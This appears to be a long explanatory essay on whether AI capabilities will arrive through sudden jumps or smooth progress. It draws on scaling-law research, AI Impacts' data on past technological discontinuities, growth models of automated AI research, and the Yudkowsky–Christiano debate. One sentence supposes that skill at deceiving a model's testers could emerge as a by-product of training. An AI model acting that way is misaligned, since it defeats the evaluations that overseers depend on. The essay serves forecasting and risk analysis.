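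They first tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles. In each, a small neural network was given a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to learn whether three particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles appeared much more often than others. Loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then fell sharply, generally sooner for the more common puzzles, while the average loss across all puzzles followed a power law.

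On real language, loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping sharply at one. Michaud and colleagues suppose that this happens because several skills help to predict the same token, but they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also warn that the sharp drops they did see could be noise, because they did not repeat the training with different random starting points.

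*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that worry with more than 110 training runs on real text, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training and levelled off again. In repeated runs, loss on the same token dropped at about the same stage, so the drops are unlikely to be random. When the researchers gave every drop the same shape and kept only its measured timing, the sum closely matched how fast total loss fell. They then gave the model more of the text it was nearly ready to learn, which made loss fall 11 per cent faster. One weakness is that they fitted an S-shaped curve to every token's loss, which favours finding one main drop.

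*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out two other problems: the original model treats skills as independent, and the skills researchers extract often mean nothing to a human reader. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) let skills build on one another. On 64 separate puzzles, the fall in total loss was 22.6 times as drawn out as the fall on a typical puzzle. When a task combined two skills, its loss could fall in two steps, one for each skill.

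The theory's more specific predictions have been less accurate. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small models to predict random walks through a randomly connected network of points. The loss followed a power law even though nothing in the data did. Smooth scaling therefore doesn't require some skills to be far more common than others in the way Michaud and colleagues assume, although their explanation may still be right for language.

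Two recent papers apply the model to bottlenecks and breakthroughs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines training when text is scarce. Repeating the same text supplies no new rare skills, so the number of skills learned depends on the size of the model and the amount of distinct text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) examines a new model design that can do certain artificial tasks the standard design cannot. On ordinary text, this all-or-nothing advantage appears as a smooth improvement in how efficiently the model learns. The paper suggests that the new ability helps with many of the small tasks that make up language.

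All this concerns a model's average performance on text. A particular ability can still appear suddenly if it depends on one skill, or on several that the model learns at nearly the same time.

### The ten-step task and "emergent" abilities

An ability can also seem to arrive suddenly because of how people score it. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, the AI must get every one right, and it has the same chance of success at each. Its chance of completing the task is then the per-step chance raised to the tenth power.

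| Success rate on each step | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | below 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the error rate on each step starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, success on the hundred-step task is still below 1 per cent after two years. It then rises to 8 per cent after three years, 28 per cent after four and 53 per cent after five. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see almost no progress for two years and then a rapid rise, even though the error rate halved every year.

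This arithmetic is central to a dispute over "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. Michaud and colleagues cite two groups, one led by Wei and one by Srivastava, that documented examples in large language models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these examples were an artefact of the scoring. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes the same effect for skills in general, where an ability that combines several smoothly improving skills can appear suddenly because their success rates multiply.

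Schaeffer's explanation works well for tests that give no credit for a partly correct answer. It does not explain the sharp drops that Wang and colleagues found, because loss on a single token is a graded measure and does not involve multiplying the chances of success at several steps. Some of the abruptness is therefore real, at least for single tokens, but it hardly shows in the total loss because there are so many tokens.

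An abrupt gain can have real consequences even when it results from how the task is scored. If a criminal's plan needs ten correct steps in a row, its chance of success rises from 11 to 90 per cent as the reliability of each step rises from 80 to 99 per cent. Such a rise is easier to foresee than a true discontinuity, because evaluators can measure the individual steps long before the whole task succeeds.

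The steps are not always independent, since an AI may notice a mistake and go back. If it corrects half its errors, its per-step success rate rises from 90 to 95 per cent, and its success rate on the ten-step task rises from 35 to 60 per cent. A general improvement in catching errors would raise performance on all long tasks, and most on the longest. A single advance could therefore cause a large gain in useful work without a comparable leap on short tasks.

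### What AI Impacts found in past technologies

If jumps are rare in technology generally, that is some reason to expect few in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measured how often jumps have happened. The researchers looked for candidates, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each candidate, they chose measures of progress, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical records.

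They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate and subtracted the time since the previous record. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, an invention that raises it to 800 today brings 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. They counted discontinuities of more than 10 years and called those of more than 100 years large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to stand out from it.

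*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of more than 10 years. There were 88 such discontinuities in total, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these occurred in 12 trends and were caused by ten events. The paper describes the circumstances of each event.

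| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once | Likely reason for the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a rapid series of ever taller pyramids |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition; the ship lost money |
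| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed after about a month |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Built to frighten Parisians, at the expense of payload and accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft finally had enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design and a very busy crossing |
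| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 | New source of energy and enormous spending |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | A missile must fly very fast to travel that far |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | New class of materials |

Transatlantic flight shows how steady improvement can produce a jump. In 1903, the first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of record-holding liners a few years later. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aircraft kept getting faster while their range was still too short. By the time they could cross, sixteen years later, they were about four times as fast as the best ships, so the transatlantic speed record rose by that much in a single day.

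Some of the jumps also depend on a narrow choice of measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per pound, but the study found no clear gain per dollar. The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate before the *Great Eastern*, and if one extends that acceleration, the ship's jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

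Several famous inventions caused no robust discontinuity in the measures the study used. For example, deaths from syphilis were already falling quickly when penicillin arrived. Chess program ratings never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend.

The broad pattern supports Christiano. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The six measures closest to a product's main purpose averaged only 0.3, and none of their discontinuities was large. These averages include jumps from unclear trends, and the last one covers only six measures, but the results fit the idea that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest.

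The study gives much less support to the idea that an old rate of progress is a ceiling. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Record temperatures for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, and then by 164 miles per hour a year. Although progress became about ninety times as fast, no new land speed record was more than ten years ahead of a single straight trend through all the records, so none was a large enough jump to count in the study.

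### Whether the base rate applies to AI

The finding that 32 per cent of trends contained a large and robust discontinuity overstates how common these are in technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps. They treat the figure as an upper bound, but only a loose one, because they investigated some trends over short periods and may have missed discontinuities. Grace also calls much of the data unreliable, though she expects the broad findings to hold.

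*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post, tried to avoid the selection problem by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Its author judged that 12 of them (24 per cent) had shown a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of those, 4 technologies or 8 per cent of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter standard. This sample is less biased, but the judgements are rougher because they rest mostly on encyclopaedia entries. Eight of the technologies also appeared in AI Impacts' study, which had found discontinuities in three of them.

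These rates imply that a large jump in any one measure is unlikely in any one year. AI Impacts' trends averaged 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, or about a 1 per cent chance per decade. For AI, the forum post's author raised the estimate to a 30 per cent chance that such a discontinuity ever happens, at a rate of about 2 per cent a year if it does, which gives about 5 per cent over ten years. The author admits that this adjustment follows no principled method. A jump in at least one important ability is more likely than a jump in any particular one. If 20 abilities each had a 0.1 per cent chance a year and were independent, the chance of at least one jump in a decade would be 18 per cent.

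A larger problem is that AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a model would have to gain 140 points at once to qualify. A sudden gain of 42 points, or three years of progress, would alarm most people who follow AI, but the study would not have counted it. In a fast-moving field, even an extreme event can equal only a few years of progress. One reader of the forum post imagined a secret government project that spent a trillion dollars on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate training runs had been growing, that ten-thousandfold leap would have equaled slightly less than four years of growth. The base rate is therefore very weak evidence about jumps of one to five years, the sizes most likely to matter for AI.

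In some ways, AI resembles past technologies that improved smoothly. Many companies compete to improve it, they work directly on making it more useful, and buyers can already use weaker versions. Copying a finished AI onto huge numbers of chips at once can magnify a jump that has already happened, but it does not cause one. AI Impacts compares this to releasing a better audio player, which can also spread to many machines quickly but only replaces a slightly worse one.

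In other ways AI resembles the exceptions. Like an aircraft without the range to cross an ocean, an AI may be far faster than people at a job but too unreliable to use for it. Once it becomes reliable enough, users get all of that speed at once. AI Impacts discusses a similar case, in which self-driving cars might already be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. It replies that people can usually combine a machine's strengths with their own before the machine takes over, as drivers do with computer navigation. But it concedes that this doesn't work for every strength, since a human driver can't be given a computer's speed.

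Christiano's argument also covers only what developers are trying to improve. An ability that emerges as a by-product, such as skill at deceiving the people who test a model, is more like a ship's size than its value to its owner. Past technologies jumped more often on measures like size.

AI Impacts has said it knows of no convincing reason to expect more discontinuity from AI than from other technologies, though it regards the question as open. It called the base rate of discontinuities "extremely low" when it had verified only about five examples. By 2020, Grace had concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Every trend in the study comes from a time when people did the research, and the forum post's author notes that the estimates for AI might apply only while people still do it.

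## The view that progress can speed up sharply without any jump

If AI takes over AI research, a better AI will also be a better researcher, so the rate of progress will depend on how capable AI already is. Capability could then pass through every intermediate level and still rise far faster than any past trend.

### A loop built from small improvements

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Their toy example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in a month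 and a half, and four finish the third doubling in a little over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so in theory infinitely many fit into eight months.

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of researchers also doubles each time. Every paper is the same small step whether progress speeds up or slows down, so the acceleration requires no breakthrough.

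### The growth equation

Most work on this question uses a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent. As before, the exponent β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

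While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies add staff and equipment, and growth in A settles at λ/β times growth in R. This ratio is the returns to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AI does the research on fixed chips, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A gives

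growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. The table uses λ = 0.6 and assumes the first doubling takes one month.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | ×0.84 | ×1 | ×1.07 | ×1.32 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 5 months | 1 month | 16 days | 2.5 days |
| Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 25 months | 10 months | 7.5 months | 4 months |

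At r = 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about two years. At r = 1.2, progress keeps speeding up, but efficiency has to double ten times before the pace doubles. Over the first year or two, the loop's initial speed can matter as much as whether r is above or below 1.

Eth and Davidson leave duplicated work out of their examples, and this omission makes r matter more. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They guess that AI has recently improved about this fast from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

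The starting speed is itself a guess. Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and suggests that full automation might cut this to a month or two, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. The chips that trained such a model could run hundreds of thousands of copies in 2025, and probably millions within a few years. However, the first AI systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people until the software became more efficient.

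### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) does this for language models and image recognition. The table shows its results as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), along with estimates for other kinds of software that Tadepalli or Eth and Davidson cite.

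| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Image recognition, used by Eth and Davidson | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | not given |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | not given |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | not given |

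Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges extend below it. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out some gains, such as entirely new abilities and better ways of using a finished model. They suggest that each omission might raise r by up to a factor of two, a judgement based on little measurement. The image-recognition figure also measures the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers that can run at once depends on the compute needed to run each one.

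All the estimates come from periods when computing power was growing. Each increase let researchers look for methods that worked only at the new scale, and they may have found the easiest ones first. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have no new scales to explore and fewer experiments to learn from. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range for r to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves the main question open. They also expect r to fall to zero as software approaches physical limits, but see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability.

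### How long each round takes

When r is above 1, the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, about 15 months after the start if r = 1.2. Nobody expects this in reality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats such a date as the point by which factors outside the model must have begun to determine progress. The model could still describe progress well over a very large range of capability before then.

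The same paper shows that progress can accelerate without ever reaching infinity. If A rises by f(A) each year, the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over all levels above the current one. That time is finite when f(A) is A raised to a power above 1. If f(A) is A log A, A never reaches infinity but still eventually outgrows every exponential.

A fixed training time has a similar effect. Suppose every new model takes three months to build, and software efficiency doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third, and so on. Efficiency is about a thousand times higher after a year and 70 billion times higher after two, but it is finite at every date. Ever shorter rounds would remove that limit, and Forethought argues that they are possible because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes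 30 times as efficient, for example, they could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

The length of each round also affects how smooth progress looks. In the three-month example, the eighth model is 256 times as efficient as the seventh, with no model in between. A gain that large would take more than two years at the illustrative recent pace of twelvefold growth a year in effective compute, but less than four months at the pace of the previous round. People who could follow the work inside the company would see a steep curve, while everyone else would see a few releases with very large gains between them.

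### Several technologies at once

In practice, chips would not stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model several technologies that help improve one another. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build on that work and explain its main condition, which applies to the whole network of technologies. Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration separately can therefore be strong enough together.

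Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips raises its own yearly gain by 0.8 per cent and the other's by 0.3 per cent. If only software improves, its yearly gain rises by a smaller percentage than software itself does, so its percentage growth slows. If both improve by 1 per cent, both yearly gains rise by 1.1 per cent, so percentage growth speeds up.

Investment creates another loop, since better AI earns more revenue, which attracts more investment to pay for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think this already happens within individual companies, but the effect still looks weak across the whole economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop and leave them out of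 their main estimate.

### More researchers or better ones

The basic equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore models two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

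A software-only intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back overall progress, as in other weak-link models. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers does not grow. Each kind of progress has its own r, and the lower of the two determines whether growth accelerates in the long run.

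Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency, the work AI does with a given amount of computing power, grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research effort grows about 2.4-fold. These estimates put r at 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with the spread of task lengths in METR's test. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to computing power. This gives an r of 3.45 for capability.

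Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. This figure depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth precisely would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

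The capability estimate assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. In practice, AI fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones, and Fithian reanalyzed METR's tasks and found that length does not predict difficulty consistently. The estimate still has a wide margin for error, because the capability condition holds as long as the horizon doubles at least every 15 months. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of that compute would stop the loop.

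### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the research. They define acceleration as self-sustaining if AI alone can keep progress speeding up, with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This requires

returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

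They set the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. For the third term, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. With returns of 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort to produce the next doubling, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

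Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers little clear benefit at the start of that period. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case the loop would be even weaker.

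They expect the loop to strengthen, and the weak-link arithmetic supports this. With the smaller of Davidson's two speed-up factors, raising automation from 50 to 55 per cent speeds up research by 11 per cent, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the pace. A loop that looks weak at half automation could therefore become strong near full automation. This helps explain why their estimate is below the threshold while Tadepalli's central estimate is just above it. They measure the loop at its present stage, while Tadepalli's condition describes the long run, as AI keeps taking over more tasks.

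A loop can also speed up progress a great deal without sustaining itself. If other inputs keep growing at the same rates, a loop with a fraction s of the strength needed to sustain itself eventually multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by at least 1/(1 − s) in these equations. A loop with half that strength would at least double the pace. Faster progress therefore doesn't by itself show that an intelligence explosion has begun, because it could still depend on companies adding chips and staff.

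Acceleration may also be brief or narrow. AI might improve some algorithms quickly and leave others unchanged, and the unchanged ones would limit overall progress. Some algorithms have little room to improve. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a growth spurt. They also think that progress might accelerate in abilities useful for AI research, such as writing code that a program can check, but not in most economically useful abilities. The ECI includes many tests of coding and mathematics, so it could rise quickly during such a narrow acceleration.

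### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He charts the loop's strength with Cunningham and colleagues' model but gets a much lower figure than they did in their rough calculation. On their numbers, a loop that weak means each ECI point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. Over the same 16 points, AI would have multiplied total research effort by 1.3 to 1.6, far less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

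Both figures could be right, since people who write code four times as fast do not produce four times as much research if they still have to wait for experiments and make the same decisions. Cunningham and colleagues accept that research output rises by less than the speed of people's own work, so their 9 per cent is closer to an upper estimate for that period than to a midpoint.

Naam also argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace because ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. This is consistent with the growth equation, in which a loop with r below 1 still helps but cannot offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with nearly any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

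The most direct evidence is the gap Naam found between AI horizons on benchmarks and on real work inside AI companies. On 1 September 2026, the leading ECI score implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If the horizon for real research takes more than 15 months to double, Tadepalli's condition for capability also fails.

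Naam's critics object that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last objection could matter a great deal at an 80 per cent threshold, because if a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, an AI would need to complete all the others to have any 80 per cent horizon. However, impossible tasks would explain a low measured level much more clearly than slow growth, and growth matters more for the strength of the loop.

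Another reply is that past averages are weak evidence of what will happen once AI does most of the research, since the loop should strengthen as automation spreads. In September, Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical pace, largely because of AI. Naam replies that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the public report, so outsiders cannot check it. Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay on his blog, remains agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions.

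In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) addresses a more general doubt about whether AI can improve itself in ways that are hard to score. One critic argued that most of the work in AI research is turning vague goals into measures that an AI cannot cheat. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but expects narrow progress in AI research to produce methods that work much more widely.

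Patel also funded a study of pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs. Most of the gains in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which are tasks for machine-learning researchers and need no expertise in other fields. Patel concludes that AI could automate this work too. The study makes it more plausible that AI could speed up its own development without waiting for outside experts, but it does not measure how strong this feedback would be. It also covers only pre-training, while much recent progress has come from later stages of training.

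### How far forecasts differ

In a pilot study METR ran in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group's forecasts have moved in both directions since then. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the group's members (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75 per cent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that faster progress in coding had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.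 A fully automated coder here means AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead adopted a new preferred forecasting method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), based on how much AI speeds up engineers. They express the speed-up as a multiple, subtract 1 and extrapolate how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, for example, successive doublings would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. The forecast depends on the doubling continuing until AI can do the whole job. At the time, Kokotajlo, the team member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029.

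Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their view sharply after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, they all forecast that, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They calculate that the acceleration METR attributed to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. Their forecast now depends heavily on METR's assessment being right, because that single assessment moved it a long way.

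Kokotajlo discussed the same question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives about 20 per cent, or 10 to 20 per cent in his own words, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both think the difference between their probabilities is small compared with what either probability would mean for society.

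Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over the software-only loop. Kokotajlo thinks it only slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He then expects AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly as research accelerates. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies high confidence that the loop would continue through many factors of ten before it stopped. He describes the scenario he doubts as perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

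The growth equation shows roughly how demanding that scenario is. Ten years of progress at 14 ECI points a year is 140 points. At 4.5 points per doubling of software efficiency, that takes about 31 doublings, or a roughly two-billionfold gain on the same chips. If the first doubling took a month, r would have to stay near 1.8 for all 31 to fit into six months with λ at 0.6, or near 1.4 with no duplicated work. Both values are within Eth and Davidson's range for fixed chips, but r would have to remain that high for the whole two-billionfold gain. AI might surpass human experts with a much smaller gain, depending on how far below them it is when the loop begins.

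## The view that removing one missing piece could bring a jump

A feedback loop can make progress very fast through small steps alone, but some researchers expect one of the steps to be large. In their view, an AI that lacks one essential part may be of little use however good its other parts are, so adding that part could turn an unimpressive system into a superhuman one.

### Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano

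In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI will come before an extremely capable one, but denied that the worse one would have nearly the same effect on the world. He argued that an AI built with 19 of the 20 critical insights may have less than 95 per cent of the ability, and that 95 per cent of the ability may bring less than 95 per cent of the effect. For example, a year before Bitcoin, there was no currency that used most of its ideas and had a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing methods, yet Yudkowsky says it broke the trend in computer Go.

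Yudkowsky uses a nuclear pile to explain how a small change could matter so much. In a pile of uranium, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. At a factor of 0.999, a chain starting with one neutron produces about 1,000 in total and dies out. At 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations and keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to have a similar threshold, with little visible change just below it and explosive growth just above it.

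The same arithmetic limits how sudden the change can be. Below the threshold, the total output per starting neutron is 1/(1 − factor), so it rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as the factor goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. Anyone measuring the output would see the threshold coming. Just above the threshold, each generation adds little. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. That takes little time in a pile because each generation lasts a fraction of a second, but if each round of AI research took a month, the same doubling would take 58 years. A threshold therefore produces a jump only if the rounds are very short or the factor climbs well above 1 within a few rounds.

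Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He argues that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would have taken off first. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, with doublings that might take twelve months, then six, then three. Yudkowsky answers that "before" could mean an hour before, since the almost-working predecessor of the first working nuclear pile was the same pile an hour earlier.

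Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how thoroughly companies explore the alternatives. Christiano thinks a single new idea often transforms one team's project but rarely the best system in a field where everyone is already trying hard. He attributes AlphaGo's lead to a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers, and estimates that the jump equaled a few years of progress. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often come from a neglected part of a large field. Total spending on military research was enormous when physicists built the first nuclear pile, but hardly any of it went to piles. Spending on AI is now far higher than in 2021, which helps Christiano's argument if companies spread the money over many approaches, but much less if nearly all of it goes to language models.

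Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet, because Yudkowsky's view permits many different histories before the end. In early 2022 they published odds on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano had, so it favours him by a modest factor of about two. It is better evidence about speed than about jumps, because Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

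Christiano's prediction about programming was more accurate. He expected a series of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would greatly speed up coding well before any intelligence explosion. Coding assistants have since improved in roughly that way, although much faster than most people expected.

### The argument from human evolution

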